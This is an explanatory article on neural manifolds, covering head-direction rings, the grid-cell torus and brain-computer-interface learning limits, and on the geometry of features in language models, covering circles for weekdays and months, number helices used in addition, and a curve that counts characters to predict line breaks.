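# Neural manifolds: from brain recordings to the geometry of features in language models

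## What neuroscientists mean by a neural manifold

In neuroscience, a neural manifold is a smooth surface with few dimensions that contains the joint activity of a large group of neurons. The idea came from recordings of dozens, and later hundreds, of cells at once. The cells did not vary independently, so the population produced only a small, orderly subset of the possible combinations of activity. From 2023 on, researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of large language models, found circles, helices and other curves in the numbers inside those models. They adopted the word "manifold" and some of the tools from neuroscience. In both fields, finding a shape is easier than showing that it matters. The points between the observed values may not mean anything, and even if every point does, the brain or model may not use the shape in its later computation.

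The basic object is the population vector. If we count the spikes (electrical pulses) from each of 100 neurons over a tenth of a second, we get a vector of 100 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 100 axes, one per neuron. The point moves as the counts change, and minutes of recording produce a cloud of points. Population geometry is the study of how these points are positioned relative to one another for different stimuli, movements or states.

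In The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, the neuroscientist Matthew Perich gave three conditions for a cloud of neural activity to count as a manifold. The activity has to stay on a surface. The surface has to be smooth and continuous, so that activity moves along it over time. And its intrinsic dimension, the number of values needed to locate a point on the surface, has to be smaller than the number of neurons. Perich expects some colleagues to disagree. Neuroscientists use the word more loosely than mathematicians, for whom a manifold is any space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. Real recordings often fail the mathematical definition because they are noisy and sparsely sampled.

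The third condition does not require a small number in absolute terms, and it does not limit the embedding dimension, which is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the surface. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, gives the example of a printed page folded into an origami crane. The paper is still a two-dimensional sheet, and one has to unfold it to read the text, but the crane has an embedding dimension of three.

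### A ring of head-direction cells

Head-direction cells track which way an animal's head is pointing. Each cell fires most when the head points in that cell's preferred direction and less as the head turns away. A plot of firing against direction is the cell's tuning curve. The preferred directions cover the whole circle, and the head's angle determines the expected firing of every cell. As the animal makes one full turn, the population vector traces a closed loop. The loop's intrinsic dimension is 1, regardless of the number of cells.

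The embedding dimension depends on the width of the tuning curves. Suppose each cell's firing followed a cosine, a + b·cos(θ − φ), where θ is the heading and φ is the cell's preferred direction. Since cos(θ − φ) equals cos θ·cos φ + sin θ·sin φ, every cell would mix the same two quantities, cos θ and sin θ, and the loop would be a flat ring in a plane. If the curves are narrow, different groups of cells fire when the animal faces north and when it faces east. As the heading changes, the population vector moves along axes where it was previously zero, so the loop bends into more dimensions. Algebraically, a narrow curve also needs cos 2θ and sin 2θ, then cos 3θ and sin 3θ, and each pair adds two dimensions.

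Most researchers start with principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers then count how many directions it takes to cover, say, 95% of the variance. These directions are all straight, so when the points lie along a curve, the count gives the dimension of the flat space around the curve rather than the dimension of the curve itself.

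De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated how much PCA overestimates a manifold's dimension. For bell-shaped tuning curves of width σ, written as a fraction of the full circle, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance is roughly 1.96/(√2·π·σ). A width of 0.2 (72 degrees) gives about 2, a width of 0.075 (27 degrees) gives about 6, and a width of 0.02 gives about 22, all for the same one-dimensional ring. Recording more cells or averaging away the noise does not reduce the overcount. De and Chaudhuri acknowledge that it may be small for real head-direction cells, which have fairly broad tuning. It becomes very large when the tuning is sharp or when a population encodes several variables at once. For eight variables, even with broad tuning, PCA would need more than 600,000 dimensions.

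### Moving a cursor within the manifold and outside it

*Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a surface fitted to recordings only summarises them or also limits what an animal can learn. Two rhesus monkeys had electrode arrays in the primary motor cortex, and a brain-computer interface turned the activity of 85 to 91 neural units (the pulses picked up at one electrode each) into the velocity of a cursor. The monkeys had to move the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, with their arms practically still.

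Each day the researchers first recorded how the units' activity varied together and fitted a flat ten-dimensional space to those patterns, which they called the intrinsic manifold. The interface located the current activity within this space, then converted that position into cursor velocity, and the researchers could alter either step. In a within-manifold change, the familiar patterns still moved the cursor, but each moved it differently, so the monkey had to relearn which pattern to use when. In an outside-manifold change, controlling the cursor well required combinations of activity that the population did not normally produce.

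The monkeys then had 400 or 600 trials to adapt. They regained good control of the cursor across 42 within-manifold sessions, but their performance stayed poor across 54 outside-manifold sessions. When the original mapping was restored, they briefly fumbled after within-manifold sessions but not after outside-manifold ones. The fumbling was a sign that they had to undo something they had learned. The researchers had matched the two kinds of change for initial difficulty, the angle between old and new mappings, and how far individual units would have to shift their tuning, so none of these explains the difference in learning.

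This is good evidence because the shape was used to predict behaviour before the learning began. However, it supports a narrower claim than the word "manifold" suggests. The method could only fit a flat space, so the experiment did not test for curved surfaces. Ten dimensions were used for consistency, although the daily estimates ranged from 4 to 16. The limit on learning also applies only over hours. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (Feulner and Clopath, 2021) points out that monkeys can learn outside-manifold mappings with progressive training over several days.

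Feulner and Clopath also simulated the experiment with an artificial network. When every simulated neuron received a correct error signal, the network learned both kinds of mapping equally well. It reproduced the monkeys' results when the signal was noisy or reached only some of the neurons. When the network had to work out the error signal from its own activity, it succeeded only for within-manifold changes. Perhaps the wiring allows the new activity patterns, and the difficulty is finding out which neurons to correct.

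### A torus in the navigation system

The best-known example of a curved manifold comes from the grid cells of the entorhinal cortex, a region that helps an animal keep track of where it is. A grid cell fires at many spots in a room, and the spots form a hexagonal lattice. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing, shifted by different amounts. If a rat walks one lattice spacing along either of two axes, the activity of the whole module returns to its starting state. The module's states therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which loops back on itself in two independent directions. Theorists had predicted a torus from models called continuous attractor networks, in which the connections between cells keep their activity within a continuous family of patterns, whatever the input.

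Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and picked out six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components, then used a method called persistent cohomology to look for holes in the resulting cloud of points. The method places a ball around every point and grows the balls until they merge. Holes open and close as the balls grow. Short-lived holes are mostly noise, while a hole that persists over a wide range of ball sizes is part of the cloud's shape. A torus should show one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this pattern, with holes that persisted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

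The torus persisted on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the lattices of individual cells. It also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when the rat was not moving through a room that could have imposed the shape. The dimension of the same cells' activity can therefore be correctly described in several ways. The activity lies on a surface of intrinsic dimension 2, which sits in an embedding space of about six dimensions, within a space that has one dimension for each of the hundred or more neurons.

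di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, went back to these recordings and asked how much of the result comes from brain rhythms. In place of a yes-or-no test they scored how torus-like each module was, from 0 to 1, and one of the six that had passed turned out to be quite far from a torus. They then shifted every spike in time by a random amount. Beyond a critical size of shift, between 103 and 484 milliseconds depending on the module, the torus fell apart, although the individual cells kept their hexagonal maps. Those times are close to the periods of two rhythms in the recordings, theta (about 125 milliseconds) and eta (about 250).

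To check the link, di Sarra and Roudi's team simulated 75 cells with hexagonal maps and no connections between them. When the cells shared a rhythm, they produced a torus much like the one from real cells. Without the rhythm, the resemblance was far weaker and varied from run to run. So hexagonal firing alone does not reliably produce the published result, but hexagonal firing with a shared rhythm can, even without an attractor network. This weakens the torus in awake animals as evidence for the attractor theory. The sleep data are harder to explain this way, because the simulated cells' firing depended on the rat's position in the room.

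### Clouds instead of curves

So far "manifold" has meant a surface traced out by a continuous variable such as heading or location. Vision researchers often use the word for the set of population responses to one kind of object. When an animal sees pictures of dogs of many breeds, from many angles and at many sizes, the population vectors form a cloud, which Chung and Abbott (2021) call an object manifold in *Neural population geometry*. Pictures of cats form another cloud. Position along the head-direction ring gives the animal's heading, but with object manifolds the task is usually to identify which cloud a response belongs to, regardless of its position within that cloud.

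The usual measure is how well a linear readout can separate the clouds of activity that different objects produce. A linear readout compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activities with a threshold, which divides the space with a flat boundary. Manifold capacity is the largest number of object clouds per neuron that such a readout can still separate when the clouds are split into two groups at random. It generalises an old result about the perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron, for which the limit is two single points per input. Clouds take up room, so their capacity is lower, and it falls as they get wider or spread in more directions. Large clouds of few dimensions may be as separable as small clouds of many. Researchers have used the measure to track how categories become easier to separate from layer to layer in artificial networks for images, speech and text.

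### A real constraint, or a product of the method?

Neuroscientists disagree about how much neural manifolds reveal about the brain. Humphries (2020) distinguished a weak principle, that reducing the dimensions of neural data is a convenient way to make sense of it, from a strong one, that the reduction shows how circuits actually operate and compute. Humphries showed that seemingly harmless choices in the analysis can make either principle appear true of the same data. Evidence for the strong principle must therefore come from something other than dimension reduction. Humphries concluded that the brain follows both principles.

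The methods can also create shapes that are not in the data. If each sample in a series resembles only its near neighbours, PCA can bend a plain ordered line into an arch. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) lists this horseshoe effect among the standing criticisms of the field.

 

The arch is then a fact about the method, and a reader who takes it for a feature of the brain has been misled.

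Low dimensionality may also come from simple tasks. Reaching for eight targets requires little variety in a monkey's motor cortex activity, and Perich accepts that such experiments should probably be expected to produce low dimensionality. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) trained artificial networks of 256 units on 20 simple laboratory tasks and found a consistently low intrinsic dimension, which they attributed to the structure of the tasks. When they applied the same method to the visual cortex of mice looking at 2,800 natural images, they found a high dimension. Their estimator accounts for curvature, so PCA's overcounting does not explain the difference. If random networks reach the same dimensionality as real recordings, as *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*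 (2026) reports, then low dimensionality alone is poor evidence of a special mechanism.

Perich, Narain and Gallego (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, reply by defining a manifold as a description of a real biological entity, "the possible collective states of a population of neurons given the constraints". These constraints can be internal, such as the connections between cells, or external, such as the animal's current behaviour. On this view, a simple task helps shape the manifold, so showing the task's influence does not refute the claim that the manifold is real. In a deliberately provocative talk, discussed on the podcast Brain Inspired, Juan Gallego went further and suggested that manifolds are as real as chairs and tables and have causal power.

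The definition accommodates the objection, but it also means that a manifold found during one narrow task may mostly reflect the task. Evidence that the shape persists when circumstances change, or that it limits what the population can do, helps address this problem. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) uses such evidence to separate two terms. It uses "subspace" when a linear method has found low-dimensional structure, and reserves "manifold" for geometry that recurs across sessions, animals or splits of the data, has a curved or looped form that linear projections miss, and has been shown to constrain activity. The grid-cell torus does well on recurrence and form. The cursor experiment provides strong evidence of constraint, but its flat ten-dimensional space would be called a subspace under this rule.

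### The counterpart in a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by passing the text through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer, and it corresponds to the population vector in neuroscience. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, such as the language of a sentence.

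Much of interpretability research has relied on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that activations are sparse sums of features, each represented by a single direction. Based on this view, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A ring of activations fits this view badly because it needs at least two dimensions and no single direction runs along it. Such a ring is an example of a feature manifold, the curve or surface that activations trace as the value of one feature varies.

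Researchers can read every number in a language model without noise and rerun the same input as often as they like, which makes interventions far easier than they were for Sadtler and colleagues. In patching, researchers replace part of an activation with its value from another input to see whether the output changes accordingly. In steering, they shift an activation during a run to change the output in a chosen way.

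## Circles for days and months: the finding of 2023–2024 and its later explanation

In 2023, most interpretability researchers worked from the linear representation hypothesis, in which each feature has one direction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote it as x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where x is the activation, b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) found 4,096 directions in a layer of only 512 neurons. So many can fit because of superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had studied in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The directions may overlap a little, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. On this view, the days of the week would be seven features, each with its own direction, and the equation does not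 require Tuesday's direction to lie between Monday's and Wednesday's.

There were already hints that this was too simple. Small networks that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) arranged numbers in circles. Adam Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted the vectors that mark each token's position in a prompt to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found a helix. Bricken and colleagues speculated about "feature manifolds". But the addition networks had learned nothing else, and GPT-2's position vectors don't encode what the text means.

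In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which first appeared in May 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for such shapes among concepts in ordinary language models. In the related-work section, they trace their circles to the addition networks, Yedidia's helix and Bricken and colleagues' speculation. They do not mention neuroscience there, although the head-direction ring would have been an obvious precedent.

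### When two dimensions make one feature

Any two unrelated features, plotted together, make a two-dimensional cloud. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a rule for when a cloud is one feature and when it is two. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some subset of inputs. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that the numbers split into two groups, a and b, in either of two ways:

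- The feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a,b) = p(a)·p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- It is a mixture if some of the inputs lie in a smaller space and the rest lie elsewhere. In symbols, p(a,b) = w·p(a)·δ(b) + (1−w)·p(a,b), where δ(b) means that b is exactly zero and the two parts never overlap. An example might be dog breeds with one axis per breed, since a dog that is a poodle has zero on every other axis.

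A feature that is neither is irreducible. A continuous circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal coordinate limits its vertical coordinate to at most two values, so the coordinates are never independent, and because no straight line passes through more than two points on the circle.

Real activations are too noisy for a yes-or-no test, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The separability index is the number of bits of information that one coordinate provides about the other, measured at the rotation where this number is smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that can fit inside a thin straight band whose half-width is a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

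For the days of the week in GPT-2, the separability index was 0.95 and the mixture index 0.475. Nearly half of the points fit into one thin band, so the result is not clean. The weekdays fall between a synthetic irreducible feature, which scored 2.68 and 0.18 on the same tests, and a synthetic reducible one, which scored 0.37 and 0.64. Engels and colleagues concede that the scores give only a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

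### How single directions led to a circle

The search used SAEs, which describe everything with single directions. An SAE could cover the plane of a circle with a few directions, but most points would then need two or more at once, and training penalises using many at a time. A large SAE does better by learning many directions spaced around the circle, so that each point needs only the nearest ones. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity (they point almost the same way).

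Engels and colleagues therefore grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity. For each group, they rebuilt the activations using only that group's directions, which removed everything else the model was representing, and plotted the result with PCA. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to intensity, which also set the radius of the circle, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

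The researchers had spotted these shapes by eye before they scored them. When they ranked 1,000 GPT-2 groups by a combination of the two indices, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the indices differently, the months fell to 105th. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and could not tell whether this was because such features are rare, because they have more than two dimensions, or because the method missed them.

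### Turning Monday into Thursday

To test whether a model uses its circle, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Combining 7 days with 7 durations gave 49 weekday prompts, and combining 12 months with 12 durations gave 144 month prompts. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly. Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

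The intervention was a form of patching. The researchers reduced the activation at the day token to its five largest principal components. They fitted a "circular probe", a linear map from those five numbers to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. If the circle encodes the day, the model should now complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday".

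They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one. In the early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

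Engels and colleagues replaced the rest of the activation with an average because a model may store a backup copy of the day elsewhere in it. This makes the test easier to pass. The result shows that the circle is enough to convey the day when any backup is gone, but the model may not rely on the circle alone in normal use. The probe also had a lot of freedom, because it fitted five adjustable numbers per coordinate to only seven days.

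A further experiment partly answers the second worry. The researchers repeated the intervention in the plane identified from the SAE groups. The SAE had learned its directions without labels for the days. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average score difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe (more negative means a stronger push towards the new answer). When they applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the SAE probe still gave −2.32, while the ordinary probe had no useful effect (0.03). The SAE plane therefore seems to be more than a product of fitting a circle to the prompts. These results don't show whether the later layers do the addition by moving around the circle.

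### The quarrel over "linear"

The paper's first title was *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and other researchers objected to the word "linear". A circle is curved, but it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so the old sum needs only a small change. Engels and colleagues still write the activation as a sum of features, but they replace each term fᵢdᵢ with Vᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is now a short list of numbers and Vᵢ is a matrix that holds one direction for each number.

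In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah traced the confusion to the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considered the second claim much more important. It means that when two features are present, the model adds their vectors, and when a feature becomes stronger, its vector gets longer without changing direction.

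This definition allows features of several dimensions but restricts their shape. Each point on the manifold lies on a ray from zero. Moving along the ray changes the feature's strength, and its meaning changes only with the angle. A multidimensional feature is then a continuous family of rays, each of which works like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. The cone that Engels and colleagues found fits this description well. Olah expected most interpretability work to adapt easily to such features, but if addition or scaling failed, researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board".

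Olah argued that continuity would be a reason to treat the days of the week as one feature, a family of rays, rather than seven separate features. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single feature. Engels and colleagues report a shift of this kind for phrases such as "very late on Monday".

They also added "One-Dimensionally" to the title and explained in a footnote that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. This settled the terminology, which the two sides had disagreed about more than the geometry.

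### Why the days form a ring

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns in which words appear near each other to explain why language models form the circle without being told that days repeat in a cycle. In English Wikipedia, how often two months occur close together relative to chance depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and March are about as closely associated as June and August, which are also two months apart.

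The measure of association between two words i and j is (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the words together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. It is zero when the words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive when they do so more often. Word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give every word a single fixed vector, learn vectors whose dot products approximate a table of these values. If the table has a symmetry, the vectors therefore have it too.

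We can work this out for a week with invented numbers. Suppose the similarity of a day to itself is 1, to the next or previous day 0.6, to a day two away 0.3, and to a day three away, the furthest apart two days can be, 0.1. In the 7 × 7 table of these similarities, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. We want seven vectors whose dot products equal the entries, and the table's eigenvectors give the axes. An eigenvector here is a list of seven numbers, one per day, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

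Let us try the list cos(2πkj/7), where j is the day and k is a whole number. Each day has one neighbour on either side at distance d. Because cos(θ+φ) + cos(θ−φ) = 2·cos θ·cos φ, those two neighbours together contribute the day's own value times 2·cos(2πkd/7). Multiplying by the table therefore rescales the whole list by

λₖ = 1 + 2·[0.6·cos(2πk/7) + 0.3·cos(4πk/7) + 0.1·cos(6πk/7)].

The same calculation works for sines, with the same factor, so the waves come in pairs.

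| Cycles per week (k) | Eigenvectors | Eigenvalue of each | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one constant list | 3.00 | removed |
| 1 | cosine and sine | 1.43 | 72% |
| 2 | cosine and sine | 0.32 | 16% |
| 3 | cosine and sine | 0.25 | 12% |

The constant list is the part that all seven days share, and PCA removes it by first subtracting the average. The remaining eigenvalues add up to 4, and the first pair accounts for 2.87 of that, or 72%. On the first two principal components, day j has coordinates 0.64·cos(2πj/7) and 0.64·sin(2πj/7), where 0.64 is √(2 × 1.43/7). These seven points are evenly spaced on a circle, in calendar order. The shape is a circle rather than an ellipse because the sine and cosine have the same eigenvalue.

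The faster waves bend the ring out of its plane, much as narrow tuning curves bend the head-direction ring. Karkada and colleagues see this in the months, whose ring looks like a saddle in three dimensions. They prove the result for any such cycle of evenly spaced words. The predicted shapes match both their Wikipedia word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

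In word embeddings, "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a common verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades over the layers if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. Historical years form an open curve instead of a ring because they do not repeat. In the word embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles.

To remove the effect of sentences that mention two months together, Karkada and colleagues reset every month–month entry to its chance value. They then built 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also have seasons, so each month's associations with the rest of the vocabulary are enough to place it. In a smaller version, ten strongly seasonal words were enough, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen"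 did not help.

The proofs cover word embeddings, which ignore context, and the theory does not yet explain the observed match with Gemma. Still, if text statistics alone can produce a circle, finding one in a model is weak evidence that the model needs it for any task. This would also explain how GPT-2 could have the circles but fail at the sums.

### One circle or twelve directions?

A second result bears directly on irreducibility. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) began with twelve features that were one-dimensional by construction. Each was either on or off, like a month that is either mentioned in a text or not, and neighbouring features tended to be on together. An autoencoder compressed the twelve values into m numbers and then reconstructed them using x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each feature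 had exactly one direction, a column of W.

When the number of dimensions, m, was below 6, the twelve feature directions formed a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the network instead put features in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference. With 12, every feature was at right angles to all the others.

Real text gave a similar result. Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of a Wikipedia corpus and compressed the lists to 1,000 dimensions. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December". Overlap between directions helps here, although the usual account of superposition treats it as noise. A passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so the overlap moves the reconstruction closer to the original list. Elhage and colleagues had already seen that networks without room to keep correlated features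 apart tend to put them close together.

Prieto and colleagues conclude that circles of months are not necessarily evidence against one-dimensional features. The indices of Engels and colleagues cannot rule out such features, since seven directions squeezed into a plane can also produce a ring of points whose coordinates depend on each other. Taken strictly, the definition even counts seven isolated points as a mixture, because we can always draw a line through one point that misses the other six. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. The case for a single two-dimensional feature therefore depends heavily on what happens between the corners.

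A circle does not necessarily mean that the model had too few dimensions. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the circle persists even when dimensions are plentiful, because word embeddings learn to match dot products to co-occurrence. The autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, and with enough dimensions it does so best without overlap. A language model is trained on a different task from either of these, predicting the next token.

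Some circles have nothing to do with co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, and it still formed circles even though no two numbers were correlated in the data. They call the features behind these circles value-coding, meaning that a linear readout can recover a quantity such as the sine or cosine of an angle. A presence-coding feature only indicates whether something is there. The addition network's accuracy fell from 100% to 3% when they removed the sine and cosine directions, but was still 94% when they kept only those directions.

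The two kinds of circle can look the same in a plot. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together, as it does for the months but not for the addition network. This check would not tell us much about Mistral's weekdays. Days co-occur in a cyclic pattern in web text, so the circle may well have come from that pattern, but Mistral could have learned to use it afterwards.

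## Number helices, a counting curve and the borrowing from neuroscience, 2025

The weekday experiments showed that a circle can encode the day of the week, but not how later layers use it. Two studies from 2025, one on addition and one on line breaks, went further by each tracing a curve from the layer where it forms to the output it affects.

### A helix for numbers

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three mid-sized models add two whole numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the 10,000 possible problems, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Most of the detailed work was on GPT-J, whose neurons are the easiest of the three to analyse.

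They ran GPT-J on single numbers and split the activations into waves. Strong waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which makes sense: evenness recurs every 2 numbers and the units digit every 10. The first principal component, meanwhile, rose in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99. A circle combined with a steady climb is a helix, so they modelled the activation h for a number a as

h(a) = C·B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)].

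The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix that gives each of the nine terms its own direction and size. An ordinary helix has one period, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call this version with four a generalized helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because its wave was strong and because we write numbers in base 10, so it is less of a discovery than the other three.

The researchers test the fit by patching. If the problem is 3 + 8, for example, they replace the activation at the 3 with the helix's value for 6 and measure how much the model's score for "14" rises. They compare this with patching in the whole activation for 6, and with patching in only its nine largest principal components. The table gives the rise in score for GPT-J at the layer where each patch worked best.

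| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the whole activation, against 74% for the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But on the last three tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components. The activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out and that the model uses even to solve x − a = 0, where the answer is a.

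### Adding by turning a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a "Clock" method, which earlier researchers had described in small networks trained on modular addition. Each number is a position on a dial, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Full turns drop out, so 504° is the same as 144°. For 6 + 8, the four dials give:

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum | Meaning |
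|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | the answer is even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | it leaves 4 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | its units digit is 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | its last two digits are 14 |

All four periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angles and only the linear term can separate them. The faster dials help distinguish neighbouring numbers, which are 36° apart on the period-10 dial but only 3.6° apart on the period-100 dial, where a little noise could turn 14 into 15.

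GPT-J adds a and b in stages. Attention heads, which copy information between tokens, bring the helices for a and b to the final token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that contain a layer's neurons) in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer. The inputs to the most important neurons also rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

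Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J performs the rotation by adding angles with the identity cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b, but they could not isolate that calculation. They treat the helix for the sum as compelling evidence of the Clock method. That seems too strong, because any method of addition has to end with the sum, and a model that represents numbers as helices would presumably represent the sum that way too. The evidence for the helix is better than the evidence for the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one method among several, and the sum's helix matters less in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested only numbers that fit in a single token. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, so it must need extra steps.

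### Counting characters in a line

The second study, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, concerns how models predict line breaks, a skill they pick up from ordinary text. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, so a model continuing such a text has to predict a line break when the next word would not fit. Tokens are not labeled with their length, so the model has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how wide the earlier lines were, and how long the next word will be.

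Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. A linear readout could recover the current character count from the activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a winding curve rather than a straight line. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but sits in a space of about six dimensions, with six principal components covering 95% of its variance.

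The researchers had found this curve through ten features from a learned dictionary, similar to that of an SAE. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, and they get wider as the count grows. For most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Activations rebuilt from these ten features follow the original curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's own direction.

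Bending the count along a curve through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable and the vectors similar in length, although the curve has to ripple. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or tiny gaps between neighbours. Giving every count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

The ripples arise because there are too few dimensions. Ideally, each point would resemble its neighbours and have zero similarity to everything further away. Suppose points on a closed loop are represented in five dimensions: a constant, a cosine and sine that complete one cycle, and another pair that completes two. With equal weights, two points separated by an angle θ have a cosine similarity of (1 + 2·cos θ + 2·cos 2θ)/5. This falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 72° and −0.25 at 108°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. Holding it at zero beyond the neighbours would take many more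 waves, and so more dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and found it in Haiku's count vectors and in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest.

### How the model senses the end of a line

The model represents the width of the previous line on a second curve, stored at the newline token. An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones by transforming both activations and taking their dot product. The larger the product, the more the head attends to the earlier token. Before the transformation, the vectors for counts and widths are poorly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. "Boundary heads" rotate one curve relative to the other so that the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly less than the width. Such a head therefore attends strongly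 to the previous newline just before the line is full, whatever the width. A one-dimensional code would not allow this, because it has no curve to rotate and the product of count and width would keep growing.

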